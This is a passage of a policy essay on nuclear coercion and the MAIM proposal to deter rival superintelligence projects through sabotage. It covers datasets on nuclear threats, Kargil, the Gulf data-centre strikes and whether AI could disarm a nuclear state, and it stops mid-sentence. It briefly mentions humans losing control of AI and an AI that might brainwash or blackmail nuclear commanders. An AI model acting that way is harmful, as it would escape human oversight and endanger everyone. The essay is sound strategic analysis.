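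To get closer to that question, they also examined 19 cases in which a state made an explicit nuclear threat, in words or by alert. The Center for Security Policy Studies (2017), at George Mason University, reports that they counted ten successes. That is 53 per cent, but comparing it with the 32 per cent for non-nuclear challengers is risky, because leaders who make nuclear threats are probably in unusual crises. Success also did not always mean that the threat had worked. Britain and France withdrew from the Suez Canal in 1956 after the Soviet Union hinted at nuclear attack, but the United States was also putting heavy financial pressure on Britain.

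Other parts of the book have similar results. According to *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, a Cato Institute page for an event about the book, nuclear states gained no extra leverage in territorial disputes and were as likely as other states to make concessions in high-stakes confrontations.

### Crises between nuclear states

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, tested his theory that a larger arsenal raises a state's critical risk by lowering its expected losses in a war. He used crises from the International Crisis Behavior dataset between 1945 and 2001 in which both sides had nuclear weapons. A state wins a crisis in this dataset if it achieves its basic goals, by whatever means.

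Kroenig's sample has 52 entries covering 26 confrontations in about twenty crises, because each pair of opponents appears twice, once from each side. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his later book, reports that the state with nuclear superiority was over ten times more likely than its opponent to achieve its basic goals. He found the same pattern in simple counts and in regressions, and it held when he controlled for conventional strength and for how states enter crises.

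A ratio of ten shows that the inferior side seldom won, but not how often the superior side did. The ratio would be the same if superior states won 50 per cent of their crises and inferior ones 5 per cent, or if the figures were 20 and 2 per cent. Most of the confrontations were also between the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States usually had the larger arsenal, but it also had the stronger navy, the richer economy and more useful allies. Statistical controls can separate the effects of these advantages only if they vary independently, and 26 confrontations provide little such variation.

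### Why the two lines disagree

Both results could be true if nuclear weapons add little against states that lack them but a larger arsenal helps against a state that has them. Sechser and Fuhrmann also looked for an advantage from a larger arsenal and found none, but their lists contain only seven threats by one nuclear-armed state against another. Three of the seven succeeded, including Kennedy's demand over Cuba. Seven cases are too few to rule out the effect Kroenig describes.

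Sechser and Fuhrmann object mainly that roughly 85 per cent of the crisis dataset's entries contain no coercive threat. During the Congo hostage crisis of 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers used American aircraft to rescue civilians from rebels, and Moscow denounced the operation. The dataset records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, so Kroenig's models treat the episode as one nuclear state beating another, although neither had demanded anything of the other. Sechser and Fuhrmann also object that the dataset does not distinguish victories won by threat from those won by force.

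Kroenig (2013) replied on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that Sechser's dataset was the faulty one. He argued that a new measure should roughly agree with established ones, but that in Sechser's data "nothing is correlated with compellent success" except a show of force. Stakes and conventional power made no difference. The effects that did appear in the article's online appendix favoured states with weaker nuclear or conventional forces, which he thought absurd. He also accused Sechser and Fuhrmann of ignoring brinkmanship theory.

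One reader objected in the comments that the conventional balance was statistically significant in only one of the appendix's 69 models. Kroenig counted seven, perhaps because he used a looser threshold. Another reader suggested that weak states avoid crises unless the odds favour them, because losing to a stronger state could be devastating. This would explain why weak states seem to do so well when they make threats. Kroenig answered that Sechser and Fuhrmann's tests had ruled this out.

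This selection problem affects both datasets. When a state gives way because it expects a threat, no threat is made and neither dataset records the case. Suppose that nuclear and non-nuclear states each have 100 disputes. Opponents of the nuclear states give way before any threat in 40, and the nuclear states make threats in the other 60 and win 12. Opponents of the non-nuclear states give way before any threat in only ten, and the non-nuclear states make threats in the other 90 and win 29. A list of these threats would show success rates of 20 per cent for nuclear states and 32 per cent for non-nuclear states, like the real one, though the nuclear states got their way in 52 disputes and the non-nuclear states in 39.

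Sechser and Fuhrmann tested for selection in several ways. If nuclear states saved their threats for the hardest disputes, their demands should concern territory or leadership more often than other states' demands do, but they do so less often (51 per cent of cases against 72). Nuclear challengers also failed when the target would have lost little by giving way, as when the United States tried to free the crew of the spy ship *Pueblo* from North Korea in 1968. A model that estimated together whether a state would make a threat and whether the threat would succeed produced much the same result. These tests make it less likely that selection hides a large advantage, but the model can correct only for causes of crises that somebody has measured, and it is hard to measure how often governments quietly drop plans because they fear a nuclear neighbour.

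Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, think that both sides of the debate have neglected selection. States that see a crisis coming can weigh their interests and forces and stay out, so those still involved as it escalates tend to be evenly matched. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, the version published in *Security Studies*, they conclude that nobody can predict the outcome of such a crisis in advance, because it depends on what the two sides signal during it. They treat surprise threats separately, because the target had no chance to stay out. If they are right, the average outcome across all crises does little to predict the next one.

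*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues instead that the findings conflict because studies select different cases. Nuclear crises work in different ways, depending on whether either side has a strong reason to strike first and how far leaders can control escalation. A Harvard working paper by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, *Survivability, Not Superiority*, proposes in its title that what matters is whether an arsenal can survive an attack.

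### Kargil as a coding problem

In the spring of 1999 Pakistani troops secretly crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan, and occupied mountain positions near the Indian town of Kargil. From there they could fire on the main road to Indian forces further north. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons the year before. Pakistan was the weaker nuclear state, although both arsenals were tiny and outsiders could only estimate their size. Its planners expected fear of nuclear war to stop India from widening the conflict and to bring in outside mediators, who would halt the fighting while Pakistan still held the new ground.

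India attacked the positions with infantry, artillery and aircraft, but ordered its aircraft not to cross the Line of Control. Outside governments did intervene, but they told Pakistan to leave. On 4 July Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, met President Bill Clinton in Washington and agreed to withdraw. By then Indian troops had retaken much of the ground.

Under Kroenig's method, Kargil counts as a crisis between two nuclear-armed states and yields two entries, one for each country. India had the larger arsenal and achieved its basic goal of regaining the territory, and Pakistan lost, so both entries support his theory. But India also had the larger army and was winning on the ground, and the gap between the arsenals was probably too small for either government to expect to suffer much less than the other in a nuclear war.

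Sechser and Fuhrmann's lists of threats by nuclear states do not include Kargil. Pakistan took the ground by stealth without first making a demand, and the dataset leaves out such military clashes. India did demand a withdrawal, but it was already fighting for one. If a researcher included India's demand, it would count as a failure because India used force. It would also fail under the looser rule, because hundreds of soldiers died on each side. The same withdrawal is therefore an Indian victory in Kroenig's data but would be a failed Indian threat in Sechser's.

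Pakistan's nuclear signalling gives a third result. It failed to keep captured territory, but it may have succeeded in confining the war to a narrow strip of mountains, because India fought within limits that led to more Indian deaths. That success would be deterrence, so neither dataset would count it as coercion. Russia had a similar result in Ukraine, where NATO stayed out of the fighting but its members kept sending arms.

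A single research team may classify the same crisis in more than one way, as Sechser and Fuhrmann do with the Soviet-Chinese crisis of 1969. They list two failed Soviet demands on China that year, including a demand that China negotiate over the disputed border. China negotiated after minor fighting, so this demand counts as a success under their looser rule. Elsewhere in their book, they call the Soviet nuclear threats "apparently successful".

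### What leaders had in mind

Statistical comparisons tend to assume that each threat was calculated, and that assumption may be wrong. In *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance* (1987), Betts used declassified documents to study how leaders made decisions in Cold War crises involving nuclear threats. He concluded that American presidents were not consciously bluffing, but were also not prepared to face the consequences if their threats failed.

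This resembles Schelling's account, but it is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to use such threats, because it suggests that presidents entered crises without having decided how much risk they would accept. If so, any estimate of critical risk would describe a limit that formed only during the crisis.

Betts also rejects the idea that the 1950s were a golden age in which the United States was hardly vulnerable. Kroenig's theory requires leaders with the larger arsenal to feel safer, but if presidents worried about Soviet retaliation even when their advantage was greatest, a smaller advantage probably gave them little extra nerve. Kroenig could reply that presidents need only have worried less than their opponents did, but that would be hard to establish from one side's archives.

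### A weaker state that demands a halt

The historical record contains very few cases in which a nuclear-armed state demanded that a stronger one stop a valuable programme already under way. Of the seven demands between nuclear-armed states on Sechser and Fuhrmann's lists, none clearly came from the state with the smaller arsenal. The closest to an exception is India's failed demand in 2001 that Pakistan suppress terrorist organisations, because the two arsenals were close in size. In 1956 the Soviet Union was much weaker than the United States, but both wanted Britain and France out of Suez.

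The closest match to a demand for a halt is from 1970, when the United States got the Soviet Union to stop building a submarine base in Cuba. However, building work near the American coast is easy to photograph, and the United States was the stronger state. Sechser and Fuhrmann found no nuclear threat in the episode, not even an implied one. The Soviet Union gave up only one base and continued its submarine programme.

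Demands for a lasting change in conduct did badly. About a third of the 41 failures were demands that a government stop some continuing activity, such as supporting rebels or persecuting a minority. Only one of the ten successes, the Cuban base, involved such a demand. The numbers are too small to prove much, but they are consistent with the idea that these demands often fail because compliance is hard to check and the activity is easy to resume later. Iraq is an example of the second problem, since it gave in to an American threat and readmitted weapons inspectors in 1997, but the same demand, again backed by a threat, failed in 1998.

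According to Sechser and Fuhrmann, the survival of the challenger or its government was not at stake in any of the failed cases. They argue that this is normal for compellence and is a main reason why compellent nuclear threats lack credibility. A state that believed it would not survive a rival's AI programme would differ in this respect from every challenger on their list of failures, and its critical risk could be much higher than theirs. It would still have to convince the rival, which would know that most governments overstate what they stand to lose.

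The one-in-five success rate for nuclear challengers is a rough starting point for judging such a demand. The target is stronger, would have to give up a lot, and would be hard to check for compliance, which are reasons to expect a lower rate. The main reason to expect a higher one would be good evidence that the weaker state's survival really was in danger.

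## The proposal to deter superintelligence projects by threat of sabotage

Some strategists already believe that a rival's AI programme could endanger a nuclear state's survival. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities across nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper argues that no great power would stand by while a rival built it alone, and that states could deter one another from trying by threatening sabotage. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

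A state can sabotage a rival's computers without involving its own nuclear forces, so Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is not necessarily brinkmanship. But the computers belong to nuclear powers, so attacking them risks war.

### Why states might sabotage a rival's project

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of the paper, argues that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could soon field weapons that nobody else could match. Its rivals could not rely on promises that it would use the lead peacefully. Such a promise from Washington would not reassure Russia, for example.

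The critics Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had doubted that one state could get so far ahead, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a small lead could grow quickly during an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done entirely by AI systems. They added that people might lose control of the resulting system, which would threaten the leading state's allies as well as its enemies.

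The original paper described a ladder of responses. A state would begin with espionage to learn what its rival was building. It could then turn to covert sabotage, with insiders tampering with a model or hackers spoiling its training. The next steps were open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and then physical strikes on the data centres. In dire circumstances, a state might threaten targets unrelated to AI or climb the existing escalation ladders between great powers.

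Hendrycks and Khoja think states could do much of this today. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI laboratories have lax security. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile, and a powerful state could block them for months or years.

The scheme's supporters expect a scramble anyway and want to make it more orderly. They advise governments to agree on ladders of sabotage, tie the threats to specific security interests, and tell one another what they will not tolerate. They also want states to let rivals verify their AI projects, and to avoid protecting the projects so heavily that rivals see a drastic escalation. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that governments which favour the scheme should build data centres in remote places, so that a rival could wreck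 them without killing many people.

### Where sabotage differs from brinkmanship

Shared risk works only if the target's leaders feel the risk and decide to give way. Kennedy's quarantine damaged none of the missiles already in Cuba, and Nixon's alerts destroyed nothing belonging to Moscow. Sabotage destroys the thing the attacker objects to, so it can work even if the target's leaders are not afraid.

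A state's critical risk, the highest probability of war it would accept, depends on its chance of getting its way. In the worked example, the challenger's limit fell from 5 per cent to about 2.6 per cent when that chance fell from certainty to one in two. In brinkmanship, this is the chance that the target gives in, but in sabotage it is the chance that the attack stops the project, which depends on backups, bunkers and passwords. A saboteur with a one-in-five chance would accept a risk of war of up to about 1 per cent.

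The lower rungs of the ladder also avoid the problem Schelling set out to solve, that a suicidal threat is hard to believe. Cyberattacks are not suicidal, and governments already launch them, so a state can credibly threaten one while keeping full control of its own actions. The problem returns higher up the ladder, because missiles landing on a nuclear power's territory could start the war the attacker wants to avoid.

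Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish MAIM from nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it acts before the danger fully develops, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme. They also argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it could never prove who was responsible.

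Brinkmanship cannot be anonymous, because the rival has to know who is objecting and to what. In 1969 Soviet officers saw American ships behaving oddly, but they had little chance of connecting this with Vietnam. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise expect a rival to learn from early attacks that it has crossed a line, but engineers who find a spoiled training run may blame their own code. Even if they suspect sabotage, they may not know which government did it or why. A state that wants its sabotage to serve as a warning must give up some secrecy.

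### Whether the threat alone would deter

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND published an early critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). They objected that a state that halts its project loses the project, and so loses about as much as it would to sabotage. The threat therefore gives it little reason to halt.

In the worked example, the target values continuing its activity in peace at 10, halting at 0 and war at −990. If a rival has a 50 per cent chance of wrecking the project, continuing is worth 5. At 90 per cent, it is worth 1, which is still better than halting. Real projects cost money, so a high enough chance of sabotage would make a project a bad investment, but that is a weak deterrent for a government that thinks it is competing for world leadership.

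The result changes if sabotage might lead to war. With an even chance of losing the project, the target should halt once the risk of war exceeds about 0.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if nobody threatened the project itself. The threat of sabotage reduces what the target can expect to gain by continuing, so it is less willing to risk a war. In this example, the threat deters mainly because both sides fear escalation, although MAIM's supporters present sabotage as the main instrument.

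Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to divert resources from research to protection. If other states tied their threats to an intelligence recursion, the rival might choose a less risky method. And if it ignored every warning, the others would know its intentions and "could then justifiably consider sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja do not say what these steps are, but for a state that has already tried lesser sabotage, the main remaining options are strikes and war.

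The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and his colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the coercive state is the one seeking total dominance, and that its rivals would be acting in self-defence. They expect international norms to shift towards their view, since mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. Until then, the leading state may regard its AI programme as lawful business and the sabotage as an attack. If both governments believe they are defending themselves, each may overestimate how soon the other will back down.

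### Whether conventional weapons could reach the targets

MAIM's escalation ladder includes physical strikes on data centres, but a state may lack conventional weapons that can reach its rival's homeland. If such a state found cyberattacks and covert sabotage insufficient, it would have few options left short of nuclear war.

The Marathon Initiative (2023), an American strategy group, noted that China could once attack the American homeland essentially only by cyberattack or strategic nuclear attack, and warned that the threat of conventional strikes was growing. But Delaney points out that China apparently cannot launch its long-range missiles, the DF-41 and DF-5B, in a way that would let the United States know they carried no nuclear warheads, so American officers might mistake a conventional attack on a data centre for the start of a nuclear one.

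Russia reduced this danger by notifying Washington before it fired the Oreshnik at Dnipro. China could do the same, and would lose little by giving up surprise because a data centre cannot move. But the Oreshnik was aimed at Ukraine, whereas a president who saw missiles heading for the United States would have about half an hour to decide whether to believe the Chinese message. The sabotage would be deliberate, but it would still carry an autonomous risk, a chance of nuclear war through misreading.

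The size of the gap in the ladder depends on how many targets an attacker would have to hit. Stopping one training run might take a few strikes, if the attacker knew where the run was. Stopping a whole country's AI research would take many more, and the country could move its work to other computers. Destroyed hardware can also be replaced within years, so even a successful campaign would probably only delay the research.

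### Delaney's estimate

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has tried to estimate how likely MAIM is to work. He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China does the sabotaging. In his version of the argument, three things have to be true:

- China expects an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, with the Communist Party out of office or the country no longer a great power. Delaney gives this a probability of about 70 per cent.
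- If so, China attacks American AI and delays it by at least six months. He puts this at about 60 per cent.
- If both of these hold, the United States backs down instead of risking a third world war. He puts this at about 60 per cent too.

Multiplying the three figures gives about 25 per cent. Taking ten percentage points off each would reduce the result to 15 per cent, and adding ten would raise it to 39. The estimate may also be too low, because a Chinese threat that made Washington slow down without any attack would count as a success for MAIM but would not meet Delaney's second condition.

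Delaney thinks China would probably notice an American breakthrough in time, because its intelligence services are capable and the breakthrough would probably take months or years. But he notes that many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. China might also expect its nuclear weapons to protect it whatever the Americans built.

Fear of escalation affects both of the other conditions. Fear of American retaliation may deter China from attacking, which makes the scheme less likely to work, while fear of nuclear war may make the United States back down, which makes it more likely to work. Each government therefore has a reason to make the other more afraid. Washington could promise severe retaliation for any sabotage, and Beijing could show that it was ready to escalate further. This part of MAIM is a contest in risk-taking of the kind Schelling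 described.

Delaney's list of possible attacks leaves out the usual tools of brinkmanship, which raise the risk of war without doing damage. A state could, for example, put its nuclear forces on alert over a rival's AI project or send its submarines to sea. Every attack on the list does damage, from cyberattacks, unattributed sabotage and the assassination of researchers up to conventional missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would destroy electronics across the United States.

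Delaney expects China to start low on the ladder, with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, and to leave time for negotiation before doing anything worse. He thinks this could show Washington where China's limits are and that China is serious, which matters because many of its past "final warnings" came to little. Such attacks should be more convincing than Russia's speeches about Ukraine. But the Americans would also learn from the first attack where they were vulnerable. They could then fix the weakness, guard their sites better or spread the work over more sites, which would make the next attack harder. An alert does not have this drawback, because it does not depend on a secret weakness in the target.

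### Why Russia may have more reason to act

Delaney remarks that Russia may have more reason than China to attack a rival's AI, because Russia cannot otherwise compete. China might wait, expecting to copy or steal whatever the Americans build before their lead becomes decisive. Russia's AI industry is weaker and so less able to exploit stolen technology. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in Russia's position might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

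Russia would also find it harder to get a deal. Delaney thinks the United States would be readier to slow down if China agreed to limit its own AI as well, but Russia has much less AI to limit. Because Russia has few AI sites, it would lose little if the United States answered sabotage by wrecking its data centres. A state that expects to lose the larger contest may also accept an exchange in which it suffers more than its opponent. Since the sabotage would not really be mutual, the United States would have to deter Russia by threatening something else. Russia's thousands of nuclear warheads would then matter to both sides, as they did in Ukraine.

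### Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026, days after the United States attacked Iran, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Amazon reported structural damage, lost power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

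Amazon groups its data centres into zones so that others can take over when one fails. Halverson, in *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech’s exposure*, reported that the attacks significantly impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates and left the remaining one under strain. AP described the disruption at the time as localised and limited, but Amazon data centres in both countries were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, reported that some data had been permanently lost. Iran may also have struck again by July, when its Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, as TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main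 data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported.

These attacks support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that data centres are physically vulnerable. The buildings are huge and hard to hide, and their guards, fences and cameras are meant to keep out intruders, not drones. Repairs can evidently take months. The attacks also show that a nuclear power's arsenal may not prevent a state without nuclear weapons from striking the property of the nuclear power's leading company during a war.

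The Iranian strikes are much weaker evidence of how a nuclear power would react to an attack at home. The data centres were in third countries within easy reach of Iran, and the United States was already at war with Iran, so the strikes did not start a war between the two. Iran also had no nuclear weapons with which to threaten retaliation, whereas an American president responding to a Russian or Chinese attack on a data centre in Virginia would risk a nuclear strike.

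Iran also hit ordinary cloud services, and the news reports mention no Iranian demand about AI. Training a leading AI model requires a different kind of site. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* describes clusters of more than 100,000 specialised chips and predicts that a single training run will soon need up to a gigawatt of power. Such sites are fewer and harder to replace than cloud servers, so they should be better targets, but a government would probably also defend them better. The Gulf strikes therefore cannot show how long an attack would delay an AI programme, or whether it would persuade a government to abandon one.

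The attacks do suggest an option short of striking a rival's homeland. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* warns that adversaries may attack data centres to disrupt economies, signal political intent or impose costs on rivals. A nuclear-armed state that is behind in AI could hit an American-owned site abroad with less risk of war than hitting one in the United States. It would also gain less, because the American government could keep its most important projects at home.

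### The American proposal to consider strikes on China

American analysts have also discussed attacking Chinese AI. In *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, August 2026), Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, recommended that the American government conduct an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. He also recommended that the government prepare to steal the technology if China developed it first.

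TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes on possible methods of attack. He thought that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and called attacks with missiles and bombs the final option, the most dangerous and most likely to escalate. He wanted officials to study that option, which is a weaker recommendation than the headlines implied. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents and hazards, is an example of the stronger reading.

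Stokes considered a case that MAIM's supporters also have in mind, in which the United States, the usual leader, fears falling behind China. The United States has far more conventional means of striking China than Russia has of striking the United States, so it would have less need of nuclear pressure. He also argued that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state might fail to turn it into wealth and military power. If he is right, the state that came second would lose less than MAIM's supporters suppose, and it should accept less risk of war to avoid coming second.

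The Chinese reaction immediately raised nuclear weapons. *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, a commentary in the state-owned Global Times, said that China and the United States were both nuclear powers and that the meaning of advocating such strikes "needs no elaboration". It made no specific threat, but it shows how easily a dispute about conventional strikes on computers becomes one about nuclear risk.

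### Vulnerable projects or resilient ones

MAIM works only if AI projects remain vulnerable and rivals can see enough of one another's work to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether they can see enough. Two of the RAND critics have since proposed other approaches. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less and rivals would have less reason to launch one. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

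In the worked example, if resilience cut the saboteur's chance of success from one in two to one in five, the highest risk of war the saboteur would accept would fall from about 2.6 per cent to 1 per cent. That would probably prevent some attacks. But unlike a well-protected nuclear missile, which threatens mainly a state that attacks first, a well-protected AI project could go on to produce what its rival fears. The lagging state would still want to stop the project but would have lost its least dangerous way of doing so, and bunkers and spare data centres do not protect a country from the danger created by a nuclear alert.

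Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, which would address the fear itself. To make the assurance believable, the leading state would probably have to slow its programme or let rivals inspect it, and it would be reluctant to do either while it believed it was winning.

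## How much a lagging state stands to lose

A nuclear-armed state that is behind in AI has reason to risk war over a rival's programme only if it expects to lose a great deal from it. In the worked example, the challenger would accept a 5 per cent chance of war to avoid a loss of 50 units, but only 0.5 per cent to avoid a loss of 5. Analysts of AI disagree about the size of the loss at least that widely. Some expect the state that comes second to lose influence abroad, while others expect it to lose its independence.

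The dispute is mostly about second-strike capability. A state that keeps this capability can refuse the demands that matter most to it, however good its rival's technology is. If superintelligence could take the capability away, the state might have to act before its rival finished building the superintelligence.

### Wrestling matches and auctions

In a chapter on AGI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons turned intense conflicts between great powers from wrestling matches, which the bigger and stronger side wins, into auctions. The winner is the side that will run a higher risk of nuclear escalation, or suffer limited nuclear damage, for what is at issue. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise the risk, so how much each side cares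 about the issue matters at least as much as its conventional forces.

Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and about 7 per cent of America's. Before nuclear weapons, a determined great power could have overrun such a country unless another great power protected it. North Korea's arsenal now makes an invasion very dangerous, and America, despite its far larger arsenal and economy, has not been able to make the Kim family give up its nuclear programme. The example is imperfect because, as Fearon notes, North Korea could also bombard Seoul with conventional missiles.

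If wealth and superior weapons bring so little leverage over a nuclear-armed state, the wealth and weapons that AGI might provide should not bring much more. AGI would change this only if its owner could destroy a rival's nuclear forces in one strike or build a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks both are unlikely, even with superintelligence.

### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear state

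A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps involving sensors, missiles, software and people would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. Fearon does not see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. Suppose an attacker must hit 100 separate targets and has a 99 per cent chance with each. The chance of hitting all of them is about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent for each target, it is about 90 per cent, which leaves almost a one-in-ten chance of nuclear retaliation. The attacker also could not be sure that the 99.9 per cent was right.

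The defending state can also make the problem harder by building decoys, or by hiding weapons on the seabed, in remote orbits or inside the rival's own territory. If AI made the oceans transparent, the state could move its missile submarines into a large lake such as Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

Missile defence would face similar difficulties. An attacker can use missiles that change course unpredictably and surround them with decoys. Even a perfect shield against missiles would leave cities exposed, because an attacker could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country, as criminals smuggle drugs, or release underwater drones near ports. Russia has already developed the Poseidon nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

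Fearon expects a cyberattack on the systems that carry launch orders to disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States can also isolate these systems more strictly from other networks. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in the chain of command, though he considers this fanciful.

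Sam Winter-Levy and his Carnegie colleague Nikita Lalwani reached broadly the same view in their interview with Rodriguez. Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Each submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attack that missed one would probably fail. Mobile launchers on land are more exposed, because AI could quickly search satellite images for them and greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to hit. A state that relies mainly on mobile launchers therefore has more reason to worry than one with many quiet submarines.

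Their main reservation is that if AI improves faster than states can adapt their forces, a state may be vulnerable for a time even though countermeasures exist. The state would probably notice if its rival filled the oceans with sensors or built huge missile defences, but it might not notice if the rival only used AI to analyse intelligence it already collected. Winter-Levy adds that bureaucracies would still need time to test such a capability before a president dared to rely on it.

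These arguments suggest that a reliable disarming strike would be very difficult, even if the lagging state lacks good AI of its own. They are weaker on what might happen in a crisis if a government merely suspected that its forces were vulnerable. Fearon accepts that states might respond to such fears with arms races and riskier ways of controlling their weapons.

### What a state could lose with its arsenal intact

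If Fearon is right, a state that is behind in AI can wait before making nuclear threats. Suppose its rival completes a superintelligence and then demands territory or a change of government. The threatened state could respond then by raising the risk of nuclear war, when it would be deterring the rival and both governments could see what it stood to lose. Demanding now that the rival halt its research would be compellence and would rest on a forecast of that loss. Waiting therefore puts the lagging state in a stronger bargaining position, provided its arsenal still works when the rival makes its demand.

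A lagging state would still lose something by waiting. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that nuclear threats are credible only when the stakes are highest. America's arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten America's survival. A state with AGI might win such wars easily. Its rivals would then lose much of their power to influence events abroad, but they could still defend their own territory.

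If they fall behind in AI, Russia could lose influence over its neighbours and China could lose any prospect of taking Taiwan by force. These losses would be serious, but they would come one at a time, and each government could decide how much risk to run over each one. China might care enough about Taiwan to run a very high risk. A lagging state that expects only losses of this kind has little reason to risk nuclear war over a rival's AI research before any of them has happened.

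Goldstein and Salib are less sure than Fearon that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI. If states thought it was failing, they might give more officers authority to launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly stops them. A weaker state might even threaten to blow up a stockpile on its own soil and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. These measures could restore deterrence, but they would also raise the autonomous risk of nuclear war for everyone. A state could therefore increase the danger to its rival by protecting itself, without making any demand about AI.

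### The case against waiting

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the opposite premise, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They do not defend this premise, because they are criticising Americans who use it to argue for racing to superintelligence. A decisive advantage would have to undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents, so China and Russia would have reason to treat an American project as a threat to their survival and might risk war to stop it.

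A lagging state would have to attack a US superintelligence project before it was complete. Katzke and Futerman observe that if rivals could still deter the United States after that, superintelligence would not have given it a decisive advantage. They expect a lagging state to consider cyberattacks, conventional strikes or even tactical nuclear weapons. It would not want a full nuclear war, which would be as bad for it as domination, but it might hope that a limited attack would not escalate, because the United States would also fear a nuclear exchange. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about the AI race in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, though the players did not face the real losses of a war.

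For Katzke and Futerman, as for Fearon, the case for acting early depends on whether the arsenal would still work later. Katzke and Futerman also think that a decisive advantage requires a very rapid leap in capability. If progress were gradual, rivals could keep up, steal the technology or intervene once the danger was clear. The lagging state would therefore have the least warning in the scenario where waiting would be disastrous.

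### The suicide region

David Tan, a finance scholar, has tried to put the pressure not to come second into a formal model. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, imagines two states that can each deploy AGI or wait. Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, and π the probability that it behaves as intended. If it does not, both states suffer a catastrophe costing D. If it does, the first state to deploy gets most of the value and the other gets a share S. Their payoffs are:

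First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

The other state: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a state compares going first with coming second. A state prefers to go first whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π),

however large D is. But deploying is worthwhile in itself, compared with a world in which nobody deploys, only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

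Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. Within it, each state deploys although it expects to be worse off than if neither had. For example, if I = 10, π = 0.8, D = 1,000 and S = 0, a state will race when AGI is worth more than 12.5, although deploying is better than neither state deploying only above 262.5. Doubling D to 2,000 raises the upper value to 512.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring either state from racing.

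Tan compares this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state considers a disarming first strike. Here π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D is the cost of retaliation and V is the value of victory. A state that waits survives, so waiting is worth about 0, and it should strike only if

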